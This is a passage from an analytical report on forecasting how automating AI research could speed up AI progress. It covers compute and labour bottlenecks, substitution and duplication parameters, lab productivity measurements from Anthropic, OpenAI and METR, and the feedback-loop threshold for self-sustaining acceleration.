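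Those who see computing power as a bottleneck can reply that the scarce input is experiments near the scale of the largest models. Methods that work in a small model sometimes fail in a large one, so researchers have to test them at close to full size. If research computing power and the largest training runs both grow ten-million-fold, a laboratory can run no more of these tests than before. On this view, computing power stayed scarce, and laboratories had to spend more on it just to run the same number of useful experiments.

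Davidson answers that researchers may learn to predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. He also argues that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing power. If these experiments were the limit on algorithmic progress, that progress should have slowed.

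The historical argument is strong evidence against an extreme bottleneck but weak evidence against a moderate one, because research labour grew over the same period. Suppose the number of large experiments halved while labour rose tenfold. If labour could not replace experiments at all, research effort would have halved. With a ρ of −0.4 between labour and large experiments, effort would have risen by about 46% (own arithmetic), so that value is compatible with a decade of steady progress.

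A laboratory could also stop enlarging its largest training runs. As algorithms improved, it could train models of the same ability with less computation and run more experiments on the same chips. It would give up the gains from larger training runs in exchange for learning about algorithms faster. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much of what researchers learn at one scale holds at the next.

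### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine reducing labour instead of increasing it. They describe three companies that each use the same total computing power, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, with 4,000 researchers and engineers working for a year. SlowCorp has 800 people, none better than the median employee at such a company, working for only one week. It gets 50 times as many chips to make up for the short time. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 workers as good as the best human researchers, working for 50 years. It represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people.

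Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if having fewer, slower and weaker staff would make progress at least ten times slower, then having more, faster and better staff should make it at least ten times faster, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster has to explain why returns to labour drop sharply just at the present level of human researchers.

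The comparison already allows for some duplication. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp, while SlowCorp has a fifth as many. With an exponent of 0.3 for the 50-fold increase and 0.7 for the fivefold decrease, each change amounts to a factor of about three.

The constant-elasticity formula can test whether the two steps should be equal. If differences in speed count in full, the two exponents apply to the numbers of workers, and quality is ignored, NormalCorp has about 155 times as much labour as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much as NormalCorp. The table shows this report's calculation of the effect on effort, with equal weights and fixed computing power.

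| ρ | How many times less effort at SlowCorp | How many times more effort at AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 13 |
| −0.2 | 23 | 6.8 |
| −0.4 | 37 | 4.2 |
| −1 | 78 | 2.0 |

The two steps match only when ρ is zero. With a negative ρ, someone can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be nearly 40 times slower and AutomatedCorp only four times faster. The argument from symmetry therefore assumes that there is no bottleneck, so it can't also be evidence that there is none.

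Greenblatt anticipates this objection but doubts that it matters much. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the usual water would not help much. Today's balance between staff and chips may be special in the same way, because laboratories adjust their budgets until money spent on each is about equally useful. He replies that computing power has already varied enormously, and that companies can't buy people who think 50 times as fast at any price, so one can't infer much about the value of speed from their budgets.

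He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same chips. They could use the farming argument to conclude, wrongly, that human-speed researchers would barely help them. But the aliens would probably have noticed that most of their chips stood idle for lack of ideas. Human researchers complain that they have too few chips, which suggests that labour is not the only scarce input now.

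Intuitions about SlowCorp are also unreliable because its staff would be using methods developed for a very different ratio of chips to people. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee (own arithmetic), and a company that had always had slow staff and plentiful chips would have automated much more of its experimentation. Part of the imagined slowdown therefore comes from the sudden change rather than the lack of labour. The thought experiment still shows that a low ceiling needs a specific explanation, but it gives little support to the figure of 20.

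### More researchers and faster researchers

Even with unlimited chips, a larger workforce can't do all its work in parallel. The duplication parameter, λ, only partly accounts for this. With λ = 0.5, a millionfold increase in effort still makes progress a thousand times faster, and the equation sets no upper limit on the speedup from a still larger workforce.

In the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. Today's engineers will not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them join it, because they need several rounds of designing, building and testing. Trammell adds a second limit to the usual model. He calls it parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing work, doing it simultaneously and combining the results.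 Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the labour and chips or the means of coordinating them.

Part of the limit comes from the experiments, because each step of a training run starts from the result of the step before. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it can't always finish each one sooner. Reducing the time the sequence takes requires new technology, such as faster chips.

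The rest comes from the researchers, who must avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next. AI systems have advantages here, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain when AI takes over research. But copies of one model also share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

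How far this limits progress depends on how fast coordination improves. If coordination improves as fast as research inputs grow, the usual equation still holds. If it lags behind inputs but improves faster than the technology under study, automated research can still accelerate without limit, though more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

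Past data can't show which case applies. Trammell thinks research has been short of people and equipment more often than of ways to coordinate them, so the historical record contains little information about the second limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to improve the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the limit moves.

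Making researchers think faster avoids some of these problems, because it creates no duplication and requires no extra meetings. Davidson and Houlden's estimates for 30 times as many researchers and for 30 times the thinking speed correspond to exponents of about 0.3 and 0.5 respectively (own arithmetic). The constant-elasticity formula also gives an exponent of 0.5 when ρ = 0 and the weights are equal.

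However, faster thinking does not shorten the experiments. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with one week of thinking and three weeks of training, or 40 weeks in all. Researchers who think 50 times as fast would finish in about 30 weeks. If each round instead took three weeks of thinking and one of training, they would finish in under 11 weeks (own arithmetic). More researchers could test many ideas in each round and so perhaps need fewer rounds, but each round would still take as long.

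A labour multiplier of 900 can therefore represent very different mixes of more workers and faster work. A forecaster should state how much comes from each, and apply the discount for duplication only to the number of workers. If L already includes that discount, applying λ to total effort counts the same loss twice.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Research labour consists of many tasks, and AI may do some extremely well and others not at all. Benjamin Jones (2025) models this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. (The equation for the pace of progress is by a different economist, Charles Jones.) In the model, every task contributes to the result, and a parameter θ sets how easily tasks can substitute for one another, as ρ does for labour and chips. The further θ is below zero, the more the least productive tasks limit the overall result.

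At θ = −1, the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how much a system speeds up when one part gets faster. Jones assumes machines of all kinds start with a third of the research budget. If they became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Removing the time those tasks take makes research 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved on the remaining tasks multiplies its speed by another 1.5 (own arithmetic). If AI did only half of the machine tasks, and the rest still needed microscopes, buildings or particle accelerators, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

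Much larger gains require AI to take over human tasks. If machines were infinitely productive and took over a quarter of what human researchers now do, research would go at most four times as fast. If they took over 90%, the limit would be 225 times the current speed. For a tenfold speed-up, AI must take over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. Beyond that point, the productivity AI needs falls quickly as it takes over more tasks. According to Jones, machines must become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of human tasks, but only about ten times if it takes over 80%.

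These limits assume that every machine task becomes infinitely productive, which is unlikely in AI research because experiments need chips. Suppose computing power for experiments takes two-thirds of the budget and gets no cheaper. Even if AI did every human task instantly and for free, research at θ = −1 would go only 2.25 times as fast, or 1.5 times as fast if the laboratory could not spend the money saved on more chips. If AI did 90% of the human tasks, and the laboratory spent the savings on both chips and the remaining human work, research would go 2.0 times as fast (own arithmetic). Automating the last 10% of human tasks therefore adds little when chips are the main limit, although it makes an enormous difference in Jones's original example.

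The value of θ for AI research is uncertain. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it below zero in all of them, with a median near −1. But they compared teams of people, not amounts of machinery. Jones notes that a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate. He expects much larger gains from AI in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research resembles software design when researchers write code, and experimental science when they wait for a training run. If θ were −0.5, the limit with 90% of human tasks automated would rise from 225 to about 3,400 (own arithmetic).

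Similar limits apply to improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes whose computing requirements add up, where AI helps to improve only one. If each process initially uses half the computing power, perfecting one can at most double overall efficiency (own arithmetic). Some components also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of their potential speed, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. Progress may therefore come in spurts that end when the components that are harder to improve become the limit.

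Each of these ceilings can rise. In Tadepalli's model, more capable AI raises the ceiling by taking over further tasks, but research approaches the ceiling only with enough computing power, or efficient enough software, to run many AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. A forecaster who projects a large labour multiplier therefore also needs to project how quickly AI will take over the tasks that only humans can do now.

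## Measuring how much AI systems add to research effort

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published several figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. The figures range from less than twofold to 52-fold, mostly because they measure different things. Few of them can be used as a labour multiplier, and converting a labour multiplier into a progress multiplier takes several more steps. If AI systems quadrupled the work that researchers get done, AI progress would at first be only about 13% to 29% faster.

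### Four kinds of measure

Activity, such as the code engineers write and the hours AI agents run, is the easiest thing to measure. Some studies measure speed by comparing how long the same task takes with and without AI. Surveys often ask about output per person, meaning all the useful work someone completes in a given period. Most forecasts require the rate at which the whole organisation improves its models, which is the hardest to measure.

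The measured gain from AI usually shrinks as the measure moves from code output to programming speed, then to a researcher's whole job, and then to the laboratory. Suppose a researcher with AI writes ten times as much code as before, but half of it is padding. She then finishes a given piece of programming five times as fast. If programming used to take half her time, she gets through her old job 1.7 times as fast (own arithmetic). The laboratory gains less than that if her experiments have to wait for chips or for a colleague's approval.

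### Code and agent hours

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Code per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years, so AI is the likely cause of the rise. But Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

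In July, METR (2026) estimated that this growth in code implies a 2.33-fold to 2.66-fold gain in researchers' productivity, assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. The true gain could be lower because AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, and some of the new code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as the code people wrote before. Because they enjoy working with AI, researchers may also write code that contributes nothing to their research.

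OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the human total. Because the figure counts running time, it doesn't show how much the agents achieved. An agent may do a day's human work in an hour, or spend that hour on an approach that fails.

OpenAI does not expect progress to speed up as much as its measures of activity do, because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate will limit it. Researchers who ran experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. Agents also still needed supervision. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight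 hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

### Speed on a task

Anthropic's figure of 52 comes from a test that it repeats with every new model. The model must speed up a program that trains a small AI system as much as possible without changing what the program does. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The figure therefore measures the program's speedup and doesn't directly measure how much faster a researcher works. Anthropic adds that it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is. The test is better evidence of how quickly models have improved at tightly defined problems.

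Randomised trials measure working speed more directly, but the best-known one is out of date. In 2025 METR found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI, though they thought it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The trial had only 16 developers, and AI tools have improved greatly since. METR began a follow-up but could not get reliable results, largely because many developers refused to do tasks without AI. If the developers who gain most from AI drop out, a trial will underestimate the benefit of AI. METR (2026) has considered shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to persuade more developers to comply.

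Researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested these skills separately from programming, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested proposed each experiment and drew conclusions from it, while the same coding agent always did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem under the same limits, and models were compared with the best human attempt.

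Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing time they used, doubled about every 15 months over the whole period and did not speed up. A forecaster who extrapolates the three-month doubling assumes that the speed of reaching a result matters more than its quality.

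The problems in TasteVal come with a quick, accurate score, which researchers at the frontier rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and they did not test the experts under the same condition. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a fundamentally new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

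TasteVal also does not test how well models choose which problem to work on, a task at which they appear weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing.

Anthropic compared models with its researchers at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first result therefore shows that a model can catch some mistakes, not that it has better judgement overall.

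### Output per person

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

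METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. One version of the value question asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, an employer would need to hire as a replacement. Speed would rise more than value if people used AI for extra tasks of minor importance. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week for a project that has little need for one.

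Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. In that trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

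Self-reports can overstate the gain by including work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on it, so the fixes were worth less than four years of labour. The wording of Anthropic's poll should have excluded most work of this kind, but the count of merged code includes it.

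Comparing the present with having no AI at all causes a different problem, because respondents have to imagine a way of working that some of them gave up long ago and may not remember well. A no-AI baseline is also wrong for many forecasts. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, which implies an improvement of about 1.5-fold over the year (own arithmetic). A forecaster whose trend in progress already includes the AI tools of early 2025 should use the 1.5-fold figure, or some of the gain will be counted twice.

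Self-reports can also be too low. A question about projects that people would have done anyway leaves out projects that only became possible with AI. In an earlier survey of 132 engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that staff used Claude for work outside their expertise; safety researchers, for example, used it to build visual displays of their data. Researchers may also stop thinking of an automated task as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. A survey of researchers would also miss the time saved by teams that support them. OpenAI reported that several teams which held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments had seen attendance fall, and one had stopped holding them.

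The evidence suggests that the fourfold estimate is more likely too high than too low. Anthropic itself thinks it is too high, and METR's estimates from the code data and from its survey are both lower. For spring 2026, a range of 1.4 to 2.7 is easier to defend. The multiplier is probably higher by now, since both the models and researchers' use of them have advanced considerably.

### The pace of the whole organisation

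In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that the overall speed-up from AI in its research and development was "well short of" twofold. METR considers this compatible with a more than twofold gain for individual researchers. Anthropic has found that the gains differ partly because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and its staff have more ideas than the company can pursue.

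A company can also check whether its models are improving faster. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. By the time of Mythos Preview, the score was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, but Anthropic attributed the change to human research in its *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic judged that the ability of a later model, Mythos 5, to automate AI research was "on the expected trendline of improvement".

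This method measures the pace of progress directly but does not show its cause. If a company uses more computing power for training, its models improve faster even if AI contributes nothing to the research. METR (2026) notes that an analyst therefore has to estimate the contributions of human research and training computation before attributing any of the progress to AI. The method also detects acceleration late, because it can be seen only once a finished model has the new capabilities.

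### From labour to progress

The fourfold figure from Anthropic's poll shows how to convert a labour multiplier into a progress multiplier. The calculation has four steps (own arithmetic):

1. Research labour rises fourfold. This takes the median answer at face value and assumes that it holds for all research staff and all of their work.
2. Research effort rises by 4^(1/3), or 1.59-fold. This assumes that labour has a weight of one-third, that the weight stays constant as labour becomes more plentiful, and that computing power for experiments does not change. With the substitution parameter ρ at −0.4 instead of zero, the rise would be 1.47-fold.
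3. Algorithmic efficiency improves 1.59 times as fast if λ is 1, and 1.26 times as fast if λ is 0.5. A λ of 1 assumes that the extra work involves no duplication.
4. Overall AI progress becomes 1.29 times as fast with λ = 1, and 1.13 times as fast with λ = 0.5. This assumes that software accounts for half of all progress and that the other half, from growth in training computation, continues at its old pace.

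The table applies the same steps to other estimates (own arithmetic).

| Labour multiplier | Basis | Effort multiplier | Initial progress multiplier, λ = 1 | Initial progress multiplier, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR's survey, lowest median for value | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 2 | METR's survey, highest median for value | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| 2.5 | METR's estimate from Anthropic's code, middle of range | 1.36 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
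| 4 | Anthropic's poll | 1.59 | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| 8 | Anthropic's merged code, if all code were equally useful | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.21 |

These multipliers apply only at first, as with any one-time increase in effort. If effort had been tripling every year, a single 1.59-fold increase above that trend would eventually add only about five months of algorithmic progress (own arithmetic).

By the same calculation, doubling overall progress would take a labour multiplier of 27 with λ = 1, and of 729 with λ = 0.5 (own arithmetic). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a different model, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and puts the requirement at about 8. Anthropic's reasoning seemed to imply that its survey figure would have to reach about 40. These last two numbers may not measure the same thing, since the 8 means that researchers work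 eight times as fast, while a survey answer has no exact meaning. Redwood Research therefore asked Anthropic to publish the model behind its conclusion or let outsiders review it.

The one-third weight comes from a 2024 cost study, made before companies spent much on agents. It could be higher or lower in more recent data. OpenAI's spending on computing power has grown threefold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. If pay per person stayed constant and research spending followed the same pattern, the share for salaries would fall from 33% to 23% in two years. A fourfold labour multiplier would then raise effort only 1.37-fold (own arithmetic).

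Spending on AI agents also pays for research labour, and it has grown very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher there used more than $600 of agent computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The average must therefore have been at least $940 a day (own arithmetic). That is about a day's pay at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for their experts. However, OpenAI's researchers probably earn more, and running the agents costs the company less than it charges customers.

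If agents cost as much as salaries and nothing else had changed since 2024, human and AI labour together would account for half of research spending, and a fourfold labour multiplier would double effort. Including the faster growth of computing power for experiments lowers the labour share to about 37% and the rise in effort to 1.67-fold (own arithmetic). The old one-third share may therefore still be roughly right, but only because two large changes, the spending on agents and the growth in computing power, offset each other.

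The TasteVal result applies to computing power rather than labour, because better choices of experiments save computing power. With a weight of two-thirds on computing power, making it 2.3 times as productive raises research effort 1.7-fold, slightly more than the 1.59-fold gain from quadrupling labour. The 95% interval gives a range of 1.1-fold to 2.7-fold (own arithmetic). The calculation assumes that a laboratory's experiments would all gain as much as those in the test, which ran one at a time on a single chip. Multiplying the two gains together would probably count some improvements twice, since researchers who say that AI quadruples their output may already include the benefit of better experiments.

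For models of feedback, it is more useful to know how much research effort rises with each improvement in AI. Cunningham and colleagues start from the 16-point difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI added nothing to productivity at the start of that period and made it four times as high by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Labour is only one input to research, so effort rises by less than this. With a one-third weight on labour, each point raises effort by about 3% (own arithmetic).

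### What laboratories could publish

AI companies already have much of the data needed to replace these assumptions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies to track, about half of which would help with the conversion.

For the labour multiplier, Chan and colleagues suggest regular staff surveys, software that records how researchers divide their time, and trials that compare people, AI systems and teams of both on the same tasks. Surveys are the cheapest of these. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers as well as the people who use the tools. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much productivity rises when models become more capable. A company could run one by giving some staff its newest model and others the previous one. Nobody would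 then have to work without AI, the requirement that undermined METR's follow-up trial.

To help outsiders estimate the weights, companies could use their existing accounts to calculate and publish the share of research spending that goes to computing power. That figure would be misleading on its own, because it counts agents as computing power although they do the work of researchers. If a laboratory spends $1 on salaries and $1 on agents for every $2 on experiments, computing power takes 75% of its budget, but only 50% goes to experiments (own arithmetic). Outsiders would also need another of the proposed metrics, which is how computing power is divided among training, experiments, internal agents and serving customers.

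Yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency would show whether progress was accelerating, but not whether AI was the cause. None of the 14 metrics would replace the experiments needed to measure λ. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances that AI systems produced. This would measure research output more directly than counting code or agent hours, if companies could agree on what counts as an advance.

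Companies have reasons to withhold some of this information. How they divide their computing power reveals their strategy to competitors, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect this information confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Companies might also understate automation to avoid regulation, which is a reason for outsiders to check the figures. Anthropic has already reported some measures of productivity and of AI's role in its research, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the company has not proposed levels at which these measures would trigger limits.

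Setting such levels would be difficult even with complete data. If progress depended on one human task, such as choosing the overall direction, the metrics could show extensive automation with little acceleration. If AI later took over that task, progress could speed up a lot while measured automation hardly changed.

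## When progress itself raises research effort

The tenfold calculation assumed that budgets fix research effort in advance. Once AI systems do research, progress also raises effort, because better algorithms make AI researchers cheaper to run or more capable, and those researchers then find better algorithms. The returns to research, r, cancelled out of the trend-years formula, but with this feedback r can determine whether a tenfold rise in effort brings five trend-years of progress or growth without limit.

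### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Suppose that AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and experiments need no computing power. Chan and colleagues reason that if AI systems become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the gain is in training efficiency, the laboratory gets more capable researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this has the same effect, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. In both cases effort is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, so R = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the standard equation gives

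(dA/dt)/A = δ·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

When r (λ/β) is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, even if the numbers of people and chips stay constant.

With less than full automation, or with experiments that need chips, effort rises less than in proportion to A. Let ε be the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by 1%. The exponent becomes λε − β, and the condition becomes

x = r·ε > 1

Here x is the strength of the feedback loop. A 1% gain in efficiency raises effort by ε%, and the extra effort eventually produces a further gain of x%. If x is above 1, each round of gains is larger than the one before.

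The r that Davidson and Houlden use covers only labour, so their median of 1.2 is already an estimate of x. If doubling A only doubles the amount of AI labour, a forecaster whose r covers all research inputs must multiply it by ε to estimate x. In the worked example, ε is one-third after full automation.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches the same threshold by asking whether a small improvement grows or fades over successive generations of AI. His version also accounts for how much of a potential gain survives review, testing and integration into the next model, so losing half of the gain halves x. But hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing x in his basic model, so fast progress is not evidence that the loop is self-sustaining.

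A group of laboratories can cross the threshold even when none of them would alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a loop strength of 0.7, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Their combined loop strength is 1.1 (own arithmetic).

### A tenfold rise with feedback

Below the threshold, lasting growth still needs more people and chips. If these outside inputs grow at a steady rate g, effort grows at g + ε·g_A. In balanced growth, algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, so

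g_A = r·(g + ε·g_A) = r·g / (1 − x)

Feedback therefore multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − x), which is 2 when x is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. Small errors in x matter more as x approaches 1. If the true value is within 0.05 of the estimate, the multiplier is between 1.8 and 2.2 for an estimate of 0.5, but between 6.7 and 20 for an estimate of 0.9 (own arithmetic).

Feedback also changes the tenfold calculation. If the feedback loop starts on the first day of the decade, the trend-years formula still holds, but (1 − x)·λ·g₀ replaces λ·g₀. The table applies this formula to a smooth tenfold rise in people and chips, in a field where effort had tripled every year without feedback. All figures are this report's own calculations.

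| Loop strength, x | Long-run multiplier | Trend-years over the decade, λ = 1 | Trend-years over the decade, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| 1 | no limit | 39 | 19 |
| 1.1 | no limit | infinite after 4.9 years | infinite after 9.8 years |

A loop strength of about 0.8 is enough to maintain the old average pace of one trend-year per year, even though people and chips grow far more slowly than before. At exactly 1, feedback cancels the growing difficulty, so the results match those of the first calculation, which left difficulty out.

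Published estimates of r cover most of this range. If ε were 0.6, x would be 0.5 with an r of 0.83 and 1.13 with an r of 1.89 (own arithmetic). Two forecasters who got the same result from the original tenfold calculation could therefore disagree about whether progress has any limit.

Data from the first year would do little to settle the disagreement. If outside inputs kept tripling every year and λ were 1, the pace after one year would be 2.1 times the old pace with x at 0.8, 2.5 times with x at 0.9 and 3 times with x at 1 (own arithmetic). These loops have very different long-run effects, but they could easily be mistaken for one another if the measurements were noisy. Burtsev likewise finds that a loop that has just passed the threshold may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

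How fast progress accelerates above the threshold also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues use averages from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.4. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises more than tenfold in 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means doubling researchers more than doubles the pace, as if they never duplicated one another's work. With the same r and a λ of 0.5, a tenfold rise would take about three and a half years (own arithmetic).

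Davidson and Houlden's median values imply a much gentler acceleration, with each doubling taking 97% as long as the last. At that rate, the pace would rise tenfold only after 66 doublings, a gain of about 20 orders of magnitude (own arithmetic). They expect software to reach its limits after 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Most of the speed-up in their median case therefore comes from the arrival of abundant AI labour, which makes software progress about eight times as fast, rather than from the loop that follows. They estimate a chance of about 60% that more than three years of progress will fit into one year.

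### Faster progress below the threshold

Ryan Greenblatt argues in the forum post *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed* that automating research would greatly speed up progress even if the feedback loop never became self-sustaining. In July 2026, Forethought released a tool that estimates the size of this speed-up. Davidson explains in *Speed-up calculator* that the tool assumes AI does all the research and computing power keeps growing at a constant rate.

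The calculator has five inputs. Two are growth rates, g_L for today's human researchers and g_C for computing power. The third, γ, describes how much more productive AI researchers become when developers train them with more computing power. After automation, the research workforce grows at γ·g_C instead of g_L. The labour share, α, determines how much this change in growth rate affects the result. The last input, the loop strength r_cog, contributes the factor 1/(1 − r_cog).

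Davidson's quick best guesses imply that software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half, overall progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the loop alone caused the software speed-up, its strength would be 0.7, and raising that strength to 0.8 would increase the speed-up from 3.3 to 5 (own arithmetic).

A commenter on Greenblatt's post did a similar calculation, assuming that automation doubles the growth rate of research labour and that labour and computing power matter equally. Software progress becomes 4.5 times as fast with a feedback factor of 3, and 3 times as fast with a factor of 2.

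The worked example gives a smaller result than Davidson's. Staff had been growing 2.3-fold a year and computing power 3.3-fold, with weights of one-third and two-thirds respectively. If AI labour now grows as fast as computing power and r is 1, the loop strength is one-third. Software progress becomes 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast (own arithmetic). Most of the gap probably comes from the low weight on labour, which weakens the loop.

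These long-run multipliers take time to reach. Greenblatt describes a simulation by the AI Futures Project in which the loop falls just short of becoming self-sustaining. The first year after full automation brings a little over two years of progress, even though the long-run multiplier near the threshold is very large. Greenblatt also expects computing power to be growing more slowly by then, so any speed-up may start from a lower baseline.

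One commenter doubted there would be any speed-up, arguing that current AI models learn deep new skills mainly when developers train a new version. Between versions they can reason quickly, but only with the skills they already have, so research that depends on a long series of new lessons would advance at the pace of model releases. Another participant replied that such systems would have automated only perhaps 98% of AI research, because finding a better way for AI to learn is part of that research. If so, the objection is mainly about how soon full automation will come. It still matters to forecasters who assume that an AI researcher who thinks 50 times as fast also learns 50 times as fast.

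### Where the loop stands now

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most explicit attempt to compare the present loop with the threshold. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and write the strength of the loop as a product of three elasticities:

x = (returns to research) × (effort gained per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms)

They put the returns to research at 1. The last elasticity is 6.5, so the index rises by about 4.5 points when algorithmic efficiency doubles (own arithmetic). The 6.5 comes from the relationship between models' scores and the computation used to train them. Using it for algorithms assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as doubling training computation does.

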